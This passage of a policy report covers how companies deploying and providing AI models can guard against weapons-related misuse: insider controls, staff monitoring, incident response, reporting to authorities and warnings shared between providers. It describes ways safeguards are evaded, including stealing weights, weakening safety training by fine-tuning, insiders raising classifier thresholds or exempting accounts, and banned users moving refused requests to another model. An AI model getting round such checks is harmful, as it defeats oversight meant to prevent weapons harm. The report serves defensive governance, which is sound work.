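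Logs are useful only if someone reads them, but agents produce far more records than a person can follow. IMDA therefore recommends pausing an agent after a serious alert and reviewing minor alerts at set times. The company should name the person who receives each kind of alert, and a deputy to cover holidays. It can then trigger a harmless alert without warning and time the response.

### When the purchasing manager is the insider

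Suppose the distributor's purchasing manager is secretly buying parts for a weapons project. He chose the agent's settings, approves its larger orders and receives its alerts. The company has given the agent its own identity and a spending limit, requires human approval and keeps a complete log, but in practice all of these controls depend on him.

The €5,000 limit would not stop him either, because twelve orders of €4,800 come to €57,600 and none of them needs approval. The limit should therefore apply both to each order and to the total over a period, counted by type of part, supplier and recipient. The distributor's list of high-risk routes already includes the motors, sensors and other parts that the limit on totals should cover.

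The distributor also needs to divide the manager's powers. The IT department should control the agent's permissions, and an export-compliance officer outside the manager's department should approve the listed parts and any new delivery address. Finance should receive the logs and compare purchases with sales and stock. If the company keeps paying for sensors that never reach its warehouse or a known customer, someone should ask where they went.

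The manager could still lie to the compliance officer about an order's purpose. But for each new order he would have to invent a customer, a project and documents that agree with the company's other records. This slows the diversion and gives more people a chance to notice it.

These controls fail if the compliance officer is working with the insider, or if the insider owns the company. In the Moscow case, the procurement manager briefed his director on the scheme, so requiring the director's signature as well would not have stopped it. In such a company, only outsiders can stop the scheme, including the company's suppliers, its bank and the provider of its AI model.

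### Insiders at the provider

An employee of the model's provider could do more damage than any customer by stealing the weights, which would let someone run the model without account checks, classifiers or logs. Zhang and colleagues explain that people can use fairly light additional training to weaken the safety training of models they have downloaded. The same would be true of stolen weights.

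Providers can require two people to authorise access to the weights and limit how fast data can leave the computers that hold them. At one megabyte per second, for example, copying a terabyte of weights would take more than eleven days, giving security staff time to notice. Anthropic announced both controls in May 2025, but it did not claim that its security standard at that time would stop sophisticated insiders.

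Theft from an AI company is a realistic concern. In January 2026, an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and supercomputers. According to the indictment, he copied information into a notes application, converted it to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. A colleague scanned his badge at the office while he was in China. The case illustrates how an employee can get round controls designed to detect ordinary copying, although Ding did not steal model weights, which are much larger files.

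An insider could also weaken the safeguards without taking the weights, for instance by raising the score at which a weapons classifier blocks a request or by exempting one account. In May 2025, after its chatbot Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, xAI announced that an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions had bypassed the company's review process. That change was easy to notice, but if a classifier stopped blocking requests for missile software from one customer, the failure might go unnoticed for months.

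Providers should therefore require a second person to approve changes to safeguards, automatically rerun a set of prohibited requests after each change, and regularly review every exemption. A deployer cannot inspect the provider's staff, but it can run its own small set of test requests each week and ask the provider for an explanation if the model suddenly answers more of them.

Some AI laws address this risk. The EU's Code of Practice calls for providers of the most capable models to protect against insider threats, among others. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased model weights from theft or modification by people inside or outside the company. Neither covers how the distributor should control its own purchasing manager.

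### What the official guidance asks for

NIST, the US standards agency, gives its best guidance on insiders in SP 800-53, a general catalogue of security controls that predates today's agents. The controls include separation of duties, approval by two people, and access reviews when employees transfer or leave. NIST's 2024 profile for generative AI lists help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons as a risk, but has no equivalent entry for conventional weapons. NIST began work specifically on agent security and identity in early 2026.

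OWASP's list of the top ten risks for agents mainly covers attacks and technical failures, such as goal hijacking, tool misuse and abuse of an agent's privileges. An insider could exploit several of these, but none of the ten headings mentions insiders or weapons.

| Guidance | Main controls | Weapons | Insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDA's agent framework | Agent identity, least access, approval at key steps, permanent logs | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
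| NIST's security catalogue | Separate duties, least access, protected logs, staff reviews | Not its subject | Covered directly |
| NIST's generative AI profile | Risk assessment, testing, incident reporting | CBRN only | Not a separate risk |
| OWASP's top ten for agents | Limits on an agent's tools, privileges and autonomy | Not a heading | Not a heading |

IMDA's framework is the most practical of these for a company setting up its first agent, but it treats tiredness and too much trust in the agent as the main risks with human approvers. It recommends looking for approvers whose decisions differ sharply from the norm, which might expose a dishonest one. Even so, the distributor could follow the framework quite closely and still let the purchasing manager approve his own orders. The distributor should combine IMDA's advice on agents with NIST's older controls on staff, and use export-control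 lists to decide which purchases need these controls.

### Monitoring employees without reading everything

An agent's log also records what employees ask it. Besides work questions, such as ones about pumps, they may ask about an illness, a dispute with a manager or a job application. A company that reads every conversation might notice an insider sooner, but it would also see a lot of personal information that it should not have.

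European law restricts such monitoring. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a Romanian company had read an employee's private messages on a work account and dismissed him. The European Court of Human Rights held that Romania had failed to protect his privacy. The Romanian courts should have checked whether the company had warned him in advance how far the monitoring went, and whether less intrusive methods were available. The EU AI Act also classes systems that monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour as high-risk. If the distributor bought a system that scored its purchasing staff for suspicious conduct, that system could be subject to stricter rules than the purchasing agent it was meant to protect.

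Employees who think their employer reads all their conversations with an agent may switch to a personal AI account, where the company has no log. They may also stop asking the agent innocent questions about export controls for fear of looking suspicious. But a company that refuses to read any conversations may be unable to work out why a buyer ordered a restricted part.

The distributor can reduce this conflict by routinely monitoring actions instead of conversations. Orders, exports, permission changes and access to controlled drawings are company business, and checking them reveals little about a person's private life. The company should tell staff in advance what it records, how long it keeps the records and who can see them. If an action raises a specific concern, two people from outside the employee's department could authorise a search of the relevant conversations, limited to certain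 dates. The company should not use the results to judge how hard people work, because that would give employees good reason to distrust the arrangement.

A company also needs a way for staff to report concerns without going through their own manager. A machinist who doubts that a part is for an irrigation pump may have noticed something missing from the order records, but is unlikely to mention it if the only person to tell is the purchasing manager.

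## What to do after misuse is found

Suppose the machinist does report the part, and the distributor's export-compliance officer finds that the buyer is one of three customers sending motors, batteries and cameras to the same address. The distributor now has to save the evidence, find out how far the project goes, stop it, tell people who can act, and fix whatever failed to catch it. Closing the accounts first may lose records and alert the customers, but if the distributor waits until it is certain, the next shipment may leave.

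A hijacked agent is an exception, because each minute of delay may let the hijacker obtain another drawing. The company should immediately disconnect the agent and cancel its keys, and treat the account holder as a witness rather than a suspect.

### Saving the evidence and finding the whole project

Many companies delete old conversations and logs automatically, so the company should first suspend deletion for the accounts concerned. It should then copy the conversations, files, tool calls, orders, payment details and login records, and note which model and safeguards were running. Someone outside the department under investigation should hold the copy. Under zero data retention, the company may have only the alert to preserve.

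The company then has to look beyond the flagged request. In the chikungunya case, Anthropic's classifier had blocked every exchange about the grant application, and a busy team might have stopped there. The investigators continued because of the military institute's role, and they found the platform that served dozens of other researchers.

Investigators should also write down the most plausible innocent explanation and look for evidence of it. Three orders to one address may come from a weapons maker, or from three small firms that use the same freight company.

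### Restricting, banning or watching

While a customer's purpose is unclear, the company can restrict the account. The distributor could hold the shipments, switch off the workshop connection and ask each customer what the parts are for. A ban makes sense once the evidence points clearly to weapons work or a customer has lied about who they are.

A company can justify monitoring the account only for a short, fixed period, with the dangerous functions turned off and a lawyer's written approval. It should normally speak to the authorities before it starts. Each day of monitoring adds to what the company knows, and that knowledge can later count against it under export and criminal law.

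Anthropic calls a weapons operation "disrupted" when it has banned every account it could link to the people behind it, but the weapons work may continue. The ban on the chikungunya platform and the removal of its relay networks delayed the operator by a few days and made him use new identities. He then sent the requests Claude would refuse to another company's model, and the research continued. Anthropic learned this only because it detected his return.

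A ban achieves least when the user already has what the AI helped build. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards, which ran on local computers with local models. Anthropic's ban ended his engineering help but left the platform running. The Yemen cell likewise kept its simulation toolkit. A ban is more effective against someone who needs a continuing service, such as one of the distributor's customers who still lacks half the parts.

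When the company bans the user, it should plan for the user's return. It can keep a list of the user's payment details, internet addresses, file names and unusual phrases, and make one person responsible for checking new accounts against it.

### Telling the authorities

In the best-known failure to report misuse, OpenAI banned a user's ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police. In February 2026, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had considered telling the police but saw no "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026). BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure* reports that the user opened a second account after the ban.

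OpenAI has since changed its referral criteria to account for users who do not reveal a target, method or date. It told the Canadian government that it would now refer the same account to the police (Malay Mail's *OpenAI says it would now alert police over potential threats* (2026)). OpenAI made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline (Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026)). The total also doesn't show how many referrals concerned weapons development.

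Imminence is a poor test for reporting weapons development, because a missile may be years from its first use. A company should ask how severe the harm could be, how far the project has got, and how good the evidence is. It also has to find someone to report to and ask whether they could do anything about it.

| What the company has found | Who takes the report | Is reporting mandatory? |
|---|---|---|
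| A planned attack | Police, or the FBI in the United States | Generally not in the US; in the UK, withholding information that might prevent terrorism can be a crime |
| A transfer of ITAR-controlled items, data or services to China or Russia | The State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls | Yes, immediately, for anyone who knows of it |
| A dual-use export for a weapons programme | BIS in the US; the national export authority in the EU | Voluntary in the US; mandatory for an EU exporter who knows |
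| A customer under US sanctions | OFAC | Yes, within ten business days, for frozen property and rejected transactions |

AI incident laws name additional bodies to report to, but they mostly cover harm that has already happened or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Each FBI field office has a specialist coordinator for cases involving chemical, biological or nuclear weapons work.

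The State Department rule could cover the anti-torpedo project if Claude's help counted as a defence service, which is unsettled. A company that reports such a case may be admitting its own violation. Regulators are usually more lenient with companies that disclose voluntarily, but some companies will still prefer to ban the user without reporting the case.

None of these bodies handles all reports that an AI company's customer is building a drone or missile. Anthropic says it shared findings with "public- and private-sector partners" but doesn't name them. Its account of the Moscow procurement case doesn't mention any warning to the sensor maker or customs.

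By contrast, US law requires online companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material to one organisation, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. OpenAI made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. A single office for weapons reports would help, but only if it had engineers who could tell a survey drone from a munition. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* points out that a duty to report does not create the capacity to respond, and that too many reports can make the serious ones harder to find.

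### Warning other providers

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta have since joined. In March 2025, the members agreed to share three kinds of information, which the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page lists as flaws in models, threats to them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security, such as improving detection or testing. According to the Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026, members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, and the Forum plans to try sharing with companies outside it.

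The Forum's examples of dangerous capabilities include CBRN weapons but not conventional ones. A member could arguably still share a missile developer's details as a threat if the developer had used fraud to get access to a model. But SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, is not a member, and neither is any start-up, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. A user banned by Anthropic could therefore switch to Grok without SpaceXAI receiving a warning through the Forum.

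Companies also contact one another directly. Anthropic told the affected AI laboratories about the chikungunya platform. In September, OpenAI's policy chief said the company had been working on AI risks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks (Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*).

A useful warning might contain account details, internet addresses, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, so two companies can compare hashes to check whether they received the same prompt without showing it to each other. Changing one word changes an ordinary hash, so this works for copied prompts and files but not rewritten ones.

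### What holds sharing back

Competition law restricts agreements between rivals, and Just Security argues that fear of it is a central reason AI companies share so little. In late 2024, US regulators withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. A company can ask for an official opinion, but the answer often takes months. The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, testified that members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. His testimony seems somewhat inconsistent with Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), which reported in April that the companies were already sharing information to detect it.

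The fear that sharing warnings about weapons misuse would break antitrust law seems exaggerated. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* distinguishes exchanging threat information from agreeing to slow development or delay a release. In 2014, US regulators advised that properly designed sharing of technical cyber threat information was unlikely to break competition law, and a warning about a missile developer's accounts is much closer to that than to price-fixing. Jonathan Kanter, a former Justice Department antitrust chief, argues that the law does not prohibit legitimate safety work. A new lawsuit does accuse AI developers of illegal coordination, but the claim concerns slowing technological progress (Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026)).

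Providers should still decide separately whether to ban the user, because a joint decision could look like a boycott.

A bill introduced in July would protect companies that share information in good faith about listed AI security risks. The Just Security article supports the bill, and its writers advised the sponsors. Those risks include help with CBRN and cyber weapons, and "weaponization" by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran that seriously threatens national security. The Yemen cell's missile would probably fall outside both categories, and so might a freelance drone team in Russia that was not acting for the state. If Congress wants providers to warn one another about such projects, it should add conventional weapons to the list.

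Regulators doubt that the companies need a full exemption from antitrust law. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, suspects them of "moat-digging", or shielding themselves from competitors. Senators nevertheless tried to add an exemption to the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) still featured debate over whether existing law was enough.

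Companies risk liability if they don't report dangerous users, but privacy law limits what they can disclose. British Columbia has sued OpenAI for failing to warn the police about the Tumbler Ridge user, though no court has yet applied such a duty to an AI company (Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*). A South Korean lawyer's column, 정 (2026), in *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯*, explains that under Korean law a company may face a negligence claim if it stays silent, but may have to prove an urgent threat to life if it hands over conversations. Looking for dangerous users may also increase a company's responsibility.

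The column recommends settling in advance who decides and by what criteria, and keeping a record that nobody can alter. In the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, the claimants allege that OpenAI's safety team recommended calling the police but managers chose only to ban the account. OpenAI disputes part of this. A signed and dated note of the decision would make such a dispute much easier to resolve.

### Checks by sellers and suppliers

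A weapons developer who gets past the AI safeguard still has to buy things. Sellers can stop the project at that point even if they know nothing about the AI, and the law requires some of them to check their customers.

| Check | Where it is mandatory | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| End use of exported goods | Partly in the US and EU | The seller may hear only a cover story |
| Synthetic DNA orders | Not generally in the US; until 2025 it was a condition of federal research funding | Buyers without federal money, and split orders |
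| Explosives ingredients | EU and UK | Covers only listed chemicals |
| Exports of chemical-weapons ingredients | Most countries, through licensing | Sales within a country |

American exporters do not have to investigate a customer unless they see warning signs. The EU is stricter about goods that Russia's weapons industry particularly wants. Since December 2024, sellers have had to assess the risk that the goods will end up in Russia. The Moscow manager looked for his German sensors through a distributor in China. If those sensors are on the EU's list of these goods, their maker should have asked where the distributor's stock goes, even if it heard that the sensors were for biomedical research.

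DNA suppliers make genetic material to order. A careful supplier compares each sequence with databases of dangerous organisms and toxins, checks who the customer is, and asks questions if the sequence matches. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) describes how US screening guidance began as voluntary advice in 2010 and later became a funding condition. Under the ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, researchers with federal life-science money had to buy from suppliers that screened.

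In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that framework within 90 days. Senator Ossoff's office (2026) complained in a June letter that more than 400 days had passed and that it was unclear whether a new one existed.

The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, introduced in January, would have the Commerce Department write binding rules. Suppliers would have to screen both orders and customers, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* adds that they would have to help detect orders split between suppliers, and that companies could be fined up to $750,000. Split orders are the laboratory equivalent of task splitting, and no supplier can detect them alone. The UK's 2024 screening guidance is voluntary,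 and the European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025.

EU law already requires sellers and online marketplaces to report suspicious transactions in listed chemicals that can be used to make explosives within 24 hours. Before selling the most restricted of these chemicals to a business, they must check what the business does, how it intends to use the chemical and the identity of someone entitled to represent it. The main US security programme for high-risk chemical sites lapsed in July 2023.

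No rule in force mentions AI agents. The rules apply to an agent's order as they do to a clerk's, but they assume that a person will answer the supplier's questions. Judging by Homeland Security Newswire, this weakness is still theoretical for biology. It is less theoretical for ordinary parts, which the Moscow manager's agents were already pricing.

An agent can send the same plausible end-use statement to fifty suppliers in a morning. If the seller also uses an agent, as the distributor does, perhaps no human will read the statement. For sensitive goods, the seller should ask for a named buyer and call that person on a number it found independently.

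### Early warning without a hearing

Anthropic argues that providers see threats that governments miss, and that early knowledge gives officials time to act. The Yemen cell's failed launch supports the first claim. The second has less support, since Anthropic reports no arrest or seized shipment in any of its eleven weapons and biology cases, although governments may have acted in secret.

Anthropic says that researchers "inadvertently disclose secrets" of defensive value when they use Claude. A foreign scientist under investigation might see this as an American company reading unpublished research and passing it to a government. Anthropic withheld the scientists' names from the public because exposure could harm them, but it does not say whether it gave those names to the authorities. If the authorities wrongly suspected a scientist, that person could lose a visa or a job without ever learning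 why.

When providers share warnings about users, a mistake can do more harm. If six companies act on one warning, an innocent virologist could lose access to every leading American model within a week. The Forum's brief limits how members may use shared information but describes no way for a suspected user to correct it.

In serious cases, providers are right to ban a user before hearing his side, because a full hearing would give a weapons developer time to copy his files. They should then tell the user which rule they think he broke, unless the police ask them not to, and have someone who did not make the decision review his reply. European data-protection law already gives people some right to human review of important automated decisions. If a provider reverses a ban, it should send the correction to everyone it warned about the user. Reports to governments should separate what the user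 typed from what the investigator inferred, and leave out names when describing the pattern of misuse is enough.

This matters most for the dual-use cases. The venom researcher had a stated medical goal, and Anthropic banned the account for evading its regional limits. Although a company can fairly end a contract over that, it is a poor reason to describe a scientist to a government as a suspected weapons maker.

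### Signs of an adequate response

Someone judging a response should first check when the first alert came, when a person read it, when the company limited the account, and when it sent a report. A three-week gap between the alert and someone reading it is a failure, even if the final ban was correct. The report should have gone to someone able to act on it, and the company should have an acknowledgement from them. The distributor should also tell its own suppliers if more parts are on order.

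The company should also be able to show that it repaired the safeguard. To test the repair, testers can rerun a harmless version of the original project, using the same disguises as the real user. The company should also know how many bans it has reversed, because no reversals out of several thousand bans may mean that nobody is reading the appeals.

By these standards, Anthropic investigated the chikungunya case well but contained it poorly, because the platform's customers could still use partners with zero data retention. Fixing this would have meant requiring those partners to identify their customers or keep enough records for Anthropic to find the platform again.
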